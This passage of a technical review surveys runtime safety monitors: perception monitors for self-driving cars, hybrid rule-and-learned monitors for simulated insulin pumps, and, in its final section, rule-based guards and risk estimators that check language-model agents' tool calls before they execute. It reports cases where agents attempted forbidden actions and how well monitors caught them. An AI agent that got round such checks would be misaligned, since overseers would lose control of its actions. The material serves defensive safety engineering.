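Because each signal misses some errors, a monitor can combine several and raise an alarm if any one of them triggers, but this also increases false alarms. Suppose a car has four checks, on brightness, reconstruction error, internal values and confidence, and each rejects 2% of normal inputs. If the checks are statistically independent, a normal input passes all four with probability 0.98⁴, or about 0.922, so together they reject about 7.8% of normal inputs. At 30 frames per second, the monitor would raise more than two false alarms per second on average.

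Checks on the same model are rarely independent. If four checks each reject 2% of normal inputs, together they reject between 2%, if they all reject the same inputs, and 8%, if they never overlap. To keep the total at 2% with four independent checks, engineers would have to set each one to reject only about 0.5% of normal inputs, and each would then catch fewer errors.

Extra checks can still be worth having. When Henzinger and colleagues monitored more layers of a network that reads handwritten digits, it raised more alarms, but most of the additional ones were correct. The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on the fallback, and is higher for a monitor that only discards a frame than for one that stops the car. Kaakai and Raffi propose watching the model over a short time window to detect persistent failures, arguing that a well-designed system should survive a single wrong output.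 Waiting for several suspicious frames would reduce brief false alarms but delay the response to real failures.

### Testing on failures absent from training

A monitor is meant to catch problems its designers did not foresee, so a fair test has to include kinds of failure they did not use for tuning. In their 2024 survey, Ferreira and colleagues list the kinds a perception monitor may face. The model may encounter an object it has no class for, such as a dog crossing the road. Fog or a faulty sensor may degrade the image. Familiar objects may look different, as when pedestrians wear winter clothes or a truck lies on its side. An attacker may alter the scene, and the model may get an ordinary image wrong.

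Dang and colleagues measured how much it helps to know the threat in advance. They tested 24 monitors against nine threats and tuned each monitor's threshold on four mixtures of data. The best results came from combining normal images with examples of the threat the monitor would face. When that threat was unknown, tuning on normal images alone worked better than adding examples of the eight other threats. They attribute this to scores varying so widely across a broad collection of threats that no single threshold suits them all.

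This finding casts doubt on many published results. Researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct output. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists, but an engineer who has never seen the threat may not be able to find that threshold.

In a 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues tested three monitors on 79 datasets that covered unknown classes, noise, severe sensor faults, changed conditions and adversarial attacks. One monitor used reconstruction error, one used boxes and one, called ODIN, used adjusted confidence scores. The researchers tuned them only on normal data and scored them from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 0 being no better than chance. On unknown classes, the scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.23. They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one.

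One exception was the reconstruction monitor's score of 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow, although it scored −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog. More worryingly, the monitors cancelled so many correct answers on normal images that the traffic-sign model's score fell from 0.96 without a monitor to between 0.50 and 0.64 with one. The monitors were also slow, taking between 25 and 222 milliseconds per image, when a camera running at 30 frames per second allows only 33.

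The thresholds probably explain part of this. The original paper on the reconstruction monitor did not specify one, so the team used the average reconstruction error in each class. If errors are spread evenly around their average, that threshold rejects about half of all normal images, and the monitor did reject 50% to 63% of them in the tests with unknown classes. ODIN divides the raw scores by 1,000 before applying softmax, which brings the confidence for all 43 traffic-sign classes close to 1/43, or 0.0233. The team set the threshold at 0.0237, the lowest value on the training data. Because the scores are so close together, a slight difference between training images and new ones can push nearly all the new ones below the threshold. ODIN rejected at least 85% of normal traffic signs in the team's tabulated results.

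The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how monitors with crude thresholds perform than of the best these signals can do. It is still relevant because a team without examples of the coming threat would face the same difficulty.

### What studies since 2025 have found

Recent work supports the distinction between unusual inputs and errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection performed poorly at detecting a model's failures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that common OOD methods are unsuited even to finding unusual inputs. Confidence methods treat uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliarity, but a model can be uncertain whether a smudged digit is a 1 or a 7 even when the digit is familiar. Methods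 based on the model's internal values treat distance from the training examples as unfamiliarity, but the two do not always coincide. Larger models, more data and combinations of the two kinds of method did not remove the problem.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) offers a partial defence of OOD detectors. It tested 21 of them and found that most could separate unusual images even from ordinary images that the model got wrong, so they do more than detect the model's errors. This is compatible with the criticism by Guérin and colleagues, because a detector that can make this distinction may well let the model's errors on ordinary images through.

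The same study found that the detectors' performance depends heavily on how developers trained the monitored model. Unusual inputs were not always easier to detect when the model was more accurate. Some developers train networks on blends of two images, or on images with a patch pasted in from another, to make them more robust. For networks trained in these ways, the detectors performed close to chance when separating right answers from wrong ones.

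Researchers have also moved from classifying whole images to finding objects in street scenes, which is closer to what a car needs. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a version of box abstraction for object detectors that performed well on two driving datasets with little extra computation. Another monitor in their survey, which looks for objects that a laser-based detector has missed, worked better with values from the network's earlier layers than from its final ones. But 10 of the 16 methods in the survey's overview were tested on at least one of three small image collections (handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs). Dario and colleagues report that few OOD methods exist for object detection, the task in their runway experiment.

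The survey concludes that no single monitor covers all the risks. It favours combining several, but then false alarms again accumulate. There is also no settled way to compare the results. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that most evaluations still score ordinary errors and unusual inputs separately, although a deployed system encounters both in the same stream of data.

### Strengths and weaknesses of learned detectors

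The best argument for a learned detector is that it can work where no rule is available. Nobody could write down which combinations of 100 neuron values are normal for a pedestrian, but a box monitor can extract them from labelled images in seconds. Engineers can also fit the detector to one model's weaknesses, which a general rule about fog or blur cannot capture, and improve it by adding data. When Henzinger and colleagues added test images of the known classes to the boxes, false alarms on those images disappeared, often with little loss in the detection of unknown classes. The test was idealised, since it reused the images that had been added to the boxes, but it shows what more complete data could achieve.

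Such data is often hard to get. In the traffic-sign experiment, each class had fewer than 1,000 training images, too few for the boxes to cover normal variation, so the researchers had to enlarge the boxes by 10%. Gaps in the data can also affect both the model and its monitor. If no training image shows a pedestrian in a winter coat, the model may miss one, and the monitor has no example from which to learn whether such a pedestrian is normal.

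Conditions also change after release. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, cite a study in which models that detect polyps in medical images found far fewer of them when the hospital or the lighting changed. They recommend keeping records of what the system did, looking for failures that the monitor missed, and recalibrating it regularly. But if a lens slowly gets dirty and engineers keep recalibrating the monitor on recent images, it will learn to accept images from a dirty lens.

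Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also suggest testing a monitor by checking whether it flags artificially altered data as unusual. This is much easier than collecting real failures, but as Guérin and colleagues point out, success on altered images does not show that the monitor catches the model's errors.

No test of this kind can prove that a learned monitor covers all dangerous inputs. A box shows only that an input outside it produced values beyond the range in the training data. The model may still get inputs inside the box wrong. Model checking worked for the airport robot's speed limit because three states were enough to describe speed, but no comparable description exists for all the images a camera might produce.

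Finally, a learned monitor's performance depends on the model it monitors. Guerin and colleagues stress that their three measures describe a monitor only for one model in one domain. When developers retrain the network, its neurons take on new values, so the old boxes no longer apply. Confidence scores change too, so developers have to reset the threshold. An autoencoder that examines only the inputs can stay as it is, but the new model may fail on different images, so engineers have to measure again how many of its errors the monitor catches.

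## Combining rules and learned detectors, and choosing among the three

People who write rules often know what to check but not where to set the threshold. A learned detector gets its thresholds from data, but it can contradict rules that any specialist could have written down. Hybrid monitors combine expert knowledge with data to try to fill the gaps in each. Engineers can learn a rule's thresholds from data, add rules to a detector's training, use a learned component to supply the facts that a rule checks, or run separate monitors and merge their alarms.

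Much of the evidence comes from insulin delivery. Xugui Zhou, Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues at the University of Virginia have compared rule-based, learned and hybrid monitors on simulated patients. An artificial pancreas treats type 1 diabetes with a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller that chooses a dose every five minutes. Too much insulin makes blood glucose fall, which can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death, while too little lets it rise, which damages tissue.

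The controllers in these studies are conventional software, not AI models. But the monitors' only inputs are the sensor readings and the controller's commands, so engineers could use the same monitors with a learned controller.

### Learning a rule's thresholds from data

Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, started from a hazard analysis and wrote 12 rules in signal temporal logic. In plain words, one of them is:

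*If blood glucose is above its target and rising, and the insulin still active in the body is falling and below β, the controller must not reduce the dose.*

Domain experts can supply the form of this rule but not the value of β, which varies between patients. To find it, the researchers injected faults into the controller, for example by freezing its inputs or setting its output to zero, and simulated the effect on the patient. An optimisation program then looked for the tightest threshold that still covered the harmful runs.

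Suppose that reducing the dose led to harm in three runs, in which the active insulin was 0.8, 1.1 and 1.3 units. The best value of β is a little above 1.3, because at 1.2 the rule would miss the third run, and at 3 it would cover all three but also forbid many harmless reductions.

The program penalises misses more heavily than loose thresholds. Let r be the distance between the threshold and the value in a harmful run, positive if the rule covers the run and negative if it misses it. The penalty is e^(−r) + r − 1/(1 + e^(−2r)). A threshold that misses a run by 2 units incurs a penalty of 5.37, while one that is 2 units too loose incurs 1.15.

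The team tested the monitors on two combinations of controller and patient simulator, with 8,820 simulated nights on each. The table gives their F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1.

| Monitor | First simulator | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| General medical guidelines | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Written rules without learned thresholds | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Best purely learned monitor | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| The same written rules with learned thresholds | 0.97 | 0.98 |

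Learning the thresholds cut the share of dangerous moments that the monitor missed from 21% to under 1% in the first simulator. In the second, it cut the false alarm rate from 5% to under 1%, although the share of dangerous moments missed rose slightly, to 2%.

The result depended on having examples of failure. When the researchers learned the thresholds from fault-free runs instead, the monitor gave no warning in 9% of hazardous runs. Fitting the thresholds to each patient also helped. For the three patients whose results the paper tabulates, thresholds learned from other people missed between 21% and 28% of dangerous moments, compared with at most 2% for the patient's own thresholds. A manufacturer would therefore have to calibrate such a monitor for each user.

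The written rules also limited the harm from unrepresentative data. On fault-free runs, the F1 scores of the purely learned monitors fell by at least 48.9%, while the hybrid's fell by 3.9%.

The hybrid monitor prevented only 54% of the hazards, even though it detected nearly all of them, about two hours ahead on average. Its fallback was crude, either stopping the insulin or giving a fixed maximum dose, and a pump can't remove insulin that is already in the body. The hybrid's false alarms caused only 8 new hazards. A learned decision tree gave the earliest warnings, but it prevented 40% of the hazards and caused 227 new ones.

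### Adding rules to a detector's training

A neural network learns by adjusting itself to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Engineers can add a second term to the loss that penalises the network for disagreeing with written rules. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, used this formula:

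*total loss = ordinary loss + w × |network's prediction − rules' verdict|*

The verdict is 1 if any rule classifies the controller's command as unsafe and 0 otherwise. The weight w sets how much the rules count. Suppose w is 0.5 and a rule classifies a command as unsafe. If the network gives a 20% probability of danger, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it gives 90%, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

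The rules influence the network only during training, so they add no computing time in operation, but they can't stop the trained network from contradicting them. Engineers who need a rule to hold every time must also check the network's output against it.

The researchers tried this on a simple network and on an LSTM, a type of network that processes sequences. These are the F1 scores on undisturbed data:

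| Monitor | First simulator | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Simple network | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Simple network trained with rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| LSTM trained with rules | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The rules helped the simple network but hurt the LSTM, so the paper's conclusion that domain knowledge improves robustness "without sacrificing accuracy" is too generous. The conclusion is roughly true of plain accuracy, which fell by one percentage point for the LSTM, but plain accuracy is easy to keep high when most moments are safe. The rules probably hurt the LSTM because, in this experiment, they had no learned thresholds and performed poorly by themselves, worse than the LSTM did.

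Training with rules helped the LSTM when its inputs were disturbed. The researchers added random noise to the sensor readings and, in a separate test, made small adversarial changes to both readings and commands. One adversarial change turned a verdict of "unsafe" with 93% confidence into "safe" with 99.98% confidence. The researchers measured the robustness error, which is the share of verdicts that changed under the disturbance. Training with rules reduced it by up to 22.2% on average for noise and up to 54.2% for the adversarial changes.

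A monitor that always gave the same verdict would have a robustness error of zero, so this measure alone can't show that a monitor is useful. But Zhou and colleagues also found that the monitors trained with rules kept higher F1 scores under both kinds of disturbance. The LSTM trained with rules had the highest scores under attack in both simulators, although it did worse than the ordinary LSTM on clean data. A designer therefore has to judge how likely disturbed inputs are before adding rules to a detector that already works well.

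### The KnowSafe experiment

In *KnowSafe*, Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) built a system that predicts hazards and calculates how to avoid them. One network predicts the patient's blood glucose over the next 30 minutes and another over the next two hours. Training penalises both for predicting changes faster than the body allows.

If either prediction goes below 70 or above 180 mg/dL, a planning program searches for a safe path back to the target range. The path must stay within limits on how fast glucose and active insulin may change. Another network then chooses the insulin doses that should produce the path. Its training includes a penalty for contradicting ten written rules about when to raise, lower, keep or stop the insulin.

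The researchers simulated 17,640 nights with injected faults, and 6,545 of these became hazardous when no safety system intervened. They reran the hazardous nights with KnowSafe and several alternatives.

| Safety system | Hazards mitigated | Time per check in normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Equations describing the patient's body | 21.1% | 87.9 ms |
| Rules alone | 50.9% | 0.12 ms |
| KnowSafe's design without the domain knowledge | 52.7% | 46.2 ms |
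| A single learned controller | 85.4% | 28.8 ms |
| KnowSafe without the path planner | 88.5% | 46.5 ms |
| KnowSafe | 92.8% | 46.5 ms |

The version without domain knowledge is the most informative comparison, because it has the same architecture as KnowSafe. Adding the knowledge raised the share of hazards mitigated by 40 percentage points. Part of the reason is that, without limits on how fast glucose and insulin may change, the planner produced many paths that a patient's body could not follow. Its paths obeyed those limits in only 3% to 32% of the simulations, depending on the simulator and prediction network, compared with 86% to 95% when the planner was given the limits.

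The rules alone failed for a different reason, which was that they could indicate a need for more insulin but not specify how much. Their score of 50.9% therefore reflects a weak fallback as well as any weakness in detection, and it is close to the 54% that the 2021 monitor achieved with a similarly crude response.

The single learned controller, which replaced the original controller's dose when the two disagreed too much, mitigated 85.4% of hazards, or about 5,590. But it also intervened unnecessarily in 96.9% of the 11,095 nights that would have ended safely, and caused new hazards in 21.3% of them, or about 2,360. That leaves a net reduction of about 3,230 hazards. The rules alone mitigated about 3,330 and caused far fewer new ones, so the learned controller's lead largely disappears when new hazards are counted. In everyday use, where safe nights should be much more common, it might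 do more harm than good.

KnowSafe intervened unnecessarily on about 600 of the safe nights (5.4%) and caused no new hazards. The safe nights also contained injected faults, which happened to be harmless, so the experiment does not show how often KnowSafe would intervene when the controller was working normally.

The rules took 121.5 microseconds per check. KnowSafe took 46.5 milliseconds, roughly 400 times as long, and another 54 milliseconds when it had to calculate a response. This delay hardly matters for an insulin pump, because the controller acts only every five minutes, but it would be too slow for a camera that delivers an image every 33 milliseconds.

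### How far the insulin results apply

One research group designed the rules, the hybrid systems and the tests, and also had to rebuild the competing methods. It adapted the single learned controller from a method for unmanned vehicles, and a team that had developed that method for insulin might have tuned it better. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, extended the work to a simulated driving system and reported average prediction accuracy up to 4.7 times that of several baselines. This suggests that the approach is not limited to insulin, although the ratio may be large only because one of the baselines was poor.

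All the patients were simulated, and each simulation covered a night without meals or exercise. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts one of the simulators for preclinical testing. Zhou and colleagues tested only the glucose predictions on real patient data, because letting KnowSafe control real patients during injected faults would have been dangerous. The average prediction error was 6.35 and 7.69 mg/dL on two real datasets, and ranged from 0.38 to 7.20 mg/dL in the simulators, depending on the simulator and how far ahead the network predicted.

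The test data also closely resembled the training data. For each patient, the researchers trained the networks on three quarters of the simulated nights and tested them on the rest, which contained the same kinds of fault. A new kind of fault could be harder to handle, as unknown threats were for the image monitors that Dang and colleagues tested.

The main experiment assumed that the sensor readings were correct and that nobody could tamper with the safety system. In a separate test, the team relaxed the first assumption. A detector looked for false sensor readings, and KnowSafe then worked from glucose values reconstructed from earlier, trusted data. The share of hazards mitigated fell only from 92.8% to 88.7%, but the share of nights with dangerously low glucose rose from 0.7% to 3.5%, and low glucose is a more immediate danger than high glucose. The team did not test attacks that compromise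 the safety system itself.

Insulin delivery suits a hybrid monitor because a few numbers describe the patient's state, doctors agree on what is dangerous, and there is plenty of time to calculate. Zhou and colleagues limit their claims to systems whose safe region engineers can define formally from a few variables. Their results are good evidence that domain knowledge improves a learned monitor under those conditions, but they do not show that it would help as much with camera images or text.

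### Letting a learned component supply the facts

With camera images, people can often write a sensible rule but cannot calculate its terms from pixels. A learned component can turn the image into facts, such as "pedestrian, 20 m ahead", which an ordinary rule then checks.

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested this combination in the CARLA driving simulator. Their rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. A neural network supplied the classifications and scores, and a small program, generated automatically from the rule, checked them. The program used less than 0.1% of the processor time the network needed.

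In 100 difficult simulations with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed the requirement 31 times without any internal sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, the network lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames when the car turned into low sun. The monitor raised an alarm because it had been tracking that pedestrian, who vanished without leaving the area ahead.

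The score of 29 out of 31 is less impressive than it looks because Yang and Wang counted failures by checking the network's output against the same requirement that the monitor enforced. This made a high detection rate likely.

In the two failures that the monitor missed, the network confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applied only to objects classified as pedestrians, so it did not trigger. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. Engineers can check that rule in a simulator because they know where the pedestrians are. A car on the road relies on the network for this information, so it could check the rule only with a second source.

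The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary simulations, but Yang and Wang's 95% confidence interval for the true false-alarm rate extends up to 3.6%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% by the same method would take about 3,700 simulations without a false alarm.

In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe the learned components that translate images into facts as often slow and brittle, with outputs that may not match what the rule's author meant. They propose writing rules about embeddings instead. An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent an image, and similar images usually have similar lists. For example, to keep a robot out of blocked aisles, an engineer could collect pictures of blocked aisles and require the embedding of the current camera image to stay a minimum distance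 from the embeddings of those pictures. This avoids having to name every object, but the rule still depends on a learned network to determine which images are similar.

Runtime assurance, the branch of engineering that includes Simplex, normally forbids safety monitors from using learned outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* relaxes this ban because simple monitors often perform too poorly to be useful. It derives formal conditions under which a monitor can use the learned component's outputs without losing its safety guarantee. A designer who feeds learned outputs to a rule without meeting such conditions can prove that the rule's logic is correct, but not that the monitor will trigger when it should.

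### Merging the alarms of separate monitors

Engineers can also keep the rule and the detector separate and combine only their alarms. This is the easiest method to add to an existing system because neither monitor has to change. The main decision is whether one alarm is enough to trigger the fallback or whether both monitors must agree.

Suppose a rule catches 60% of the model's errors and raises a false alarm on 2% of correct outputs, while a learned detector catches 80% and raises a false alarm on 5%. Assume also that their alarms are statistically independent, which engineers have to test in practice.

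If an alarm from either monitor is enough, an error gets through only when both miss it. The probability of that is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so together they catch 92% of errors. A correct output avoids a false alarm only if both accept it, which has probability 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931, so the false alarm rate is 6.9%.

If both monitors must raise an alarm, they catch 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of errors, and the false alarm rate is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%.

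The table shows what this means for a model that produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| Fallback triggers on | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 60 | 198 | 23% |
| Detector alone | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Either alarm | 92 | 683 | 12% |
| Both alarms | 48 | 10 | 83% |

The right choice depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm. Adding the rule to the detector, so that either can trigger the fallback, catches 12 more errors and causes 188 more false alarms. This is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 16 times as much harm as a false alarm. Missing a pedestrian is easily that much worse if the false alarm only slows the car, but it may not be if the false alarm stops the car on a motorway.

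A designer can also use different fallbacks depending on which monitors raise an alarm. The car could slow down if one monitor raises an alarm and stop only if both do. It would then slow down or stop for 92 of the 100 errors but make only about 10 unnecessary stops.

KnowSafe merges alarms in this way inside a single system, since either of its two prediction networks can trigger a response. The false alarm rate was 0.3% in one simulator and 1.2% in the other for the 30-minute network, and 6.1% and 3.9% for the two-hour network. The complete system's rate was 5.4%, close to the two-hour network's. Zhou and colleagues accept the extra false alarms to get earlier warnings. To save time, KnowSafe runs the two-hour network only when the 30-minute one predicts no hazard.

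### Choosing a monitor

Engineers should choose a monitor separately for each hazard, because one machine may face dangers that a simple rule can catch and others that only a learned detector can. The table lists six questions to ask, in a sensible order. The times come from the insulin experiments and would differ on other hardware.

| Question | Rule-based monitor | Data-driven monitor | Hybrid monitor |
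|---|---|---|---|
| Is the hazard observable? | Needs a measurement of the hazard | Can use indirect signs, such as internal values | Can estimate a missing measurement with a learned component |
| Can people specify it? | Needs a complete rule, including thresholds | Needs no rule | Needs the form of a rule, or rules for part of the danger |
| Are failure data available? | Can work without them | Needs them to set the threshold well | Needs them to learn thresholds, though simulated faults may do |
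| What proof is demanded? | Allows a proof of the logic | Offers test results | Allows a proof of the written part only |
| How much time is there? | About 0.1 ms | About 1 to 50 ms | About 0.25 ms with learned thresholds, about 50 ms for KnowSafe |
| What does a false alarm cost? | Wide safety margins cause more | Unfamiliar but harmless inputs cause more | Requiring both alarms prevents most, but causes more misses |

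**Is the hazard observable?** No monitor can detect a hazard that doesn't affect its inputs. Zheng and colleagues point out that some properties depend on hidden physical states or on the future, and that others take too long to calculate during operation. Even a quantity that seems measurable may be an estimate. The insulin monitors, for example, calculate active insulin from past doses. If a blocked tube stops the insulin from reaching the patient, the estimate is wrong, and any rule that uses it is unreliable. When a hazard is unobservable, the designer should add a sensor or restrict where the system operates before choosing an algorithm.

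The choice depends partly on how much of the rule people can specify. If engineers can write the whole rule, they should normally start with that. If they know its form but not its thresholds, they can learn those from data. If they can't calculate its terms from the sensor data, a learned component can supply them. A purely learned detector makes sense when people can't describe what the danger looks like, as with unusual patterns inside a neural network. Dario and colleagues note that even if someone could write rules about individual neuron values, they would mean nothing to a safety assessor.

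A rule can also be clear but too narrow. *EvoEye* (2026), a proposal for monitoring self-driving software, criticises rules such as a minimum time to collision because they cover only known patterns of conflict. It also finds that many learned monitors watch only part of the system, such as the camera images, and miss failures that arise between modules. So a learned detector does not necessarily cover more than a rule.

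**Are failure data available?** Real accidents are rare, but engineers with a good simulator can produce failure data by injecting faults, as the insulin researchers did. Without such data, they can write rules from a hazard analysis or fit a detector to normal operation. The miss rate will then be uncertain, so they should keep some other protection in place.

The choice among the three depends partly on what proof is required. Yang and Wang argue that monitors generated from formal rules suit ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, because engineers can verify the simple mechanism that backs up a network they can't verify. This argument is strongest when the rule uses direct measurements. If the rule's threshold is learned, it also needs statistical evidence that the value is right. If a learned model supplies the facts the rule uses, there must be evidence that those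 facts are correct. A detector trained with rules is still a neural network, so an assessor who wants a guarantee will need a written check on its output.

**How much time is there?** The choice depends on both the time available for computing and the time between a fault and the resulting hazard. In the 2021 insulin study, the hazard came about three hours after the fault on average, so an early prediction left time to act. A car may have less than a second, so a fast rule with a strong fallback may be safer than a more accurate detector that responds a few frames later.

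**What are the consequences of a false alarm?** *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which tests a learned monitor for object detection, proposes that a good monitor should make the system safer without making it less available. Few monitors fully achieve this, so designers have to decide how much availability to give up. When they weigh false alarms, they should also count any harm the fallback causes, as the single learned controller in the KnowSafe experiment shows.

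A car that must brake for obstacles illustrates these questions. A laser can measure distance, and the stopping-distance formula is known, so a rule should trigger the emergency brake. The braking rate in that formula depends on the road surface, and engineers can learn it from recorded stops on wet and dry roads. To brake harder for pedestrians than for moving vehicles, the car needs a learned component to tell them apart. A learned detector can also flag strange images that no rule describes. It may raise many false alarms, so its alarm should only slow the car unless another monitor confirms the danger.

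## Monitoring language-model agents with rules, classifiers or both

A language-model agent acts through tools, such as functions that look up a record or send an e-mail. Many of its actions are easier to check than a camera image, because they consist of named fields (which customer, what amount, which address) that ordinary code can read. Others contain free text, and whether such an action is acceptable depends on what the text means.

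For example, an online pharmacy might use a customer-service agent that is allowed to read the customer database, write to it and send e-mail. A customer writes that she has moved and that her last parcel arrived damaged. The agent looks up her record, changes her address, adds a £20 credit to her account and asks the courier to redirect a parcel already on its way.

| Proposed action | Question | What can decide it |
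|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's record | Is this the customer in the conversation? | A rule that compares two customer numbers |
| Change the address | Has the customer confirmed the new one? | A rule that looks for her confirmation |
| Add a credit | Is the amount within the £50 limit? | A rule that compares two numbers |
| E-mail the courier | Is the courier an approved recipient? | A rule that checks a list |
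| E-mail the courier | Does the message disclose something private? | A classifier that reads the text |

Suppose the agent writes to the courier, "Please send the parcel to 5 Mill Lane instead. It's urgent, because she can't miss another dose." The courier is an approved recipient, so the message passes every rule in the table, but the second sentence reveals something about the customer's health. A list of banned words would miss this unless it included "dose", and then it would also hold up ordinary messages to the pharmacist. The pharmacy needs a guard model, a learned classifier that screens the text, to judge such a message.

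### Enforcing a rule outside the model

A language model can use a database only by writing a request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Ordinary software reads the request and runs the tool. Engineers can make that software check each request against a rule, which applies even when the model misreads its instructions. The rule protects the database only if every route to it passes through this check.

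Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For the pharmacy, one might be:

*When the agent is about to send an e-mail (trigger), if the recipient is neither the customer's address on file nor an approved partner (condition), hold the message and ask a member of staff (response).*

The software pauses each e-mail request and checks the recipient against the list of permitted addresses. If the recipient is on the list, the software sends the message. If not, it can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a preset action or have the language model reconsider. The last option is the weakest because it relies again on the model that made the bad request.

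The monitor has to check an action before the agent takes it, because some actions, such as sending an e-mail, cannot be undone. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on agent guardrails, gives irreversible effects as one reason the classical theory of program monitors does not apply directly to agents. Another reason is that some conditions depend on fallible judgements, so any guarantee about them holds only relative to those judgements.

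Rules also need facts from a source other than the agent. If the agent reports that the customer has confirmed her new address, the rule should check the customer's own messages. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested an airline agent on a task in which the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. The agent handled the task correctly in all 16 runs with a rule that read the booking record, and in at most 1 of 16 without it.

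Designers must also decide what happens when a fact is missing. If the fraud warning field is empty, the rule "Block the credit if the account has a fraud warning" lets the credit through, while "Block the credit until the account has passed a fraud check" stops it. Reddy and colleagues made their rules allow the action if the checking code crashed, which avoids needless interruptions in an experiment but would be a poor choice for medical data.

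A rule works best when each tool has separate, well-defined fields. *Tether* (2026) compares rules for tools that each write or copy a file with rules for a general command line, where every action is a string of text. A rule can match calls to the file tools exactly, but it can only approximate the same intention on the command line. The pharmacy should therefore give its agent a tool that changes one address rather than one that runs any database command.

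### How well written rules work

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. This share rises to the paper's headline figure of over 90% if one leaves out two categories in which the agent had not written the faulty code it was asked for. People who inspected the flagged programs judged about one in six harmless.

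For a household robot, 12 rules covered 250 risky tasks, and one rule about pouring liquids covered 96 of them. The rules cut the share of hazardous tasks the robot carried out from as much as 79% in a category to zero, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the driving tests, the rules prevented traffic violations in all 8 scenarios. The researchers wrote the coding and household rules from descriptions of the risks in the test collections, so these results show how well rules work against risks that somebody has already listed.

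The rules added little delay. Evaluating the conditions took 2.83 ms on average for the coding agent, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 ms for the robot, whose runs lasted 9.82 seconds.

The airline experiment by Reddy and colleagues is closer to the pharmacy case. It used τ²-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks, in which the airline's booking tools accept any well-formed request even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool returning an error. The experiment added four rules that compared each proposed change with the current booking. GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model, completed 29.6% of its runs without the rules and 42.0% with them. In a larger repeat, the rates were 30.8% and 43.1%.

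Blocking actions helps an agent finish its work, because a forbidden change to a booking makes the task fail, while a refusal with a reason gives the agent a chance to try something else. The agent does not always take that chance, and in one task it repeated the blocked request and failed all five runs.

The four rules varied in accuracy. The cancellation rule was right all 161 times it blocked a request, but the baggage rule was right only 2 times out of 42. Its other 40 blocks stopped changes that the correct solution required. Code gives the same result every time, but *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness." A team should therefore audit each rule separately, because good overall accuracy can hide a rule that is usually wrong.

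Rules also add little where the tools already refuse forbidden requests. On eight retail tasks with such tools, adding rules lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be due to chance, although a bug in one rule explains much of it. Strong models can benefit from rules too. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% on the airline tasks, but that test was not repeated.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote the policy in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and tested five models on the same benchmark. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. The study used the same policy to block calls and to count violations, so the zero is less informative than the finding that task success did not change significantly. Four of the five models completed more tasks when the guard told them which rule they had broken than when it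 only refused the call.

All these rules apply only once the agent proposes a forbidden action. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is designed to intervene earlier. Experts choose the conditions that matter, such as whether a stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. A program then counts, over recorded runs, how often each combination leads to each of the others. The monitor uses these counts to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe.

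Suppose that after the pharmacy's agent opens more than 20 customers' records in one conversation, it drafts a bulk e-mail 40% of the time, and half of those e-mails break a rule. The risk of a violation is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the probability of staying safe is 80%. If the threshold for that probability is 90%, the monitor intervenes as soon as the agent has opened the records.

In household tasks, this approach reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% when the monitor prompted the agent to reconsider, but the agent completed only 80% as many tasks as before. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed even fewer tasks. Each check took less than 50 ms.

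### Training and placing a guard model

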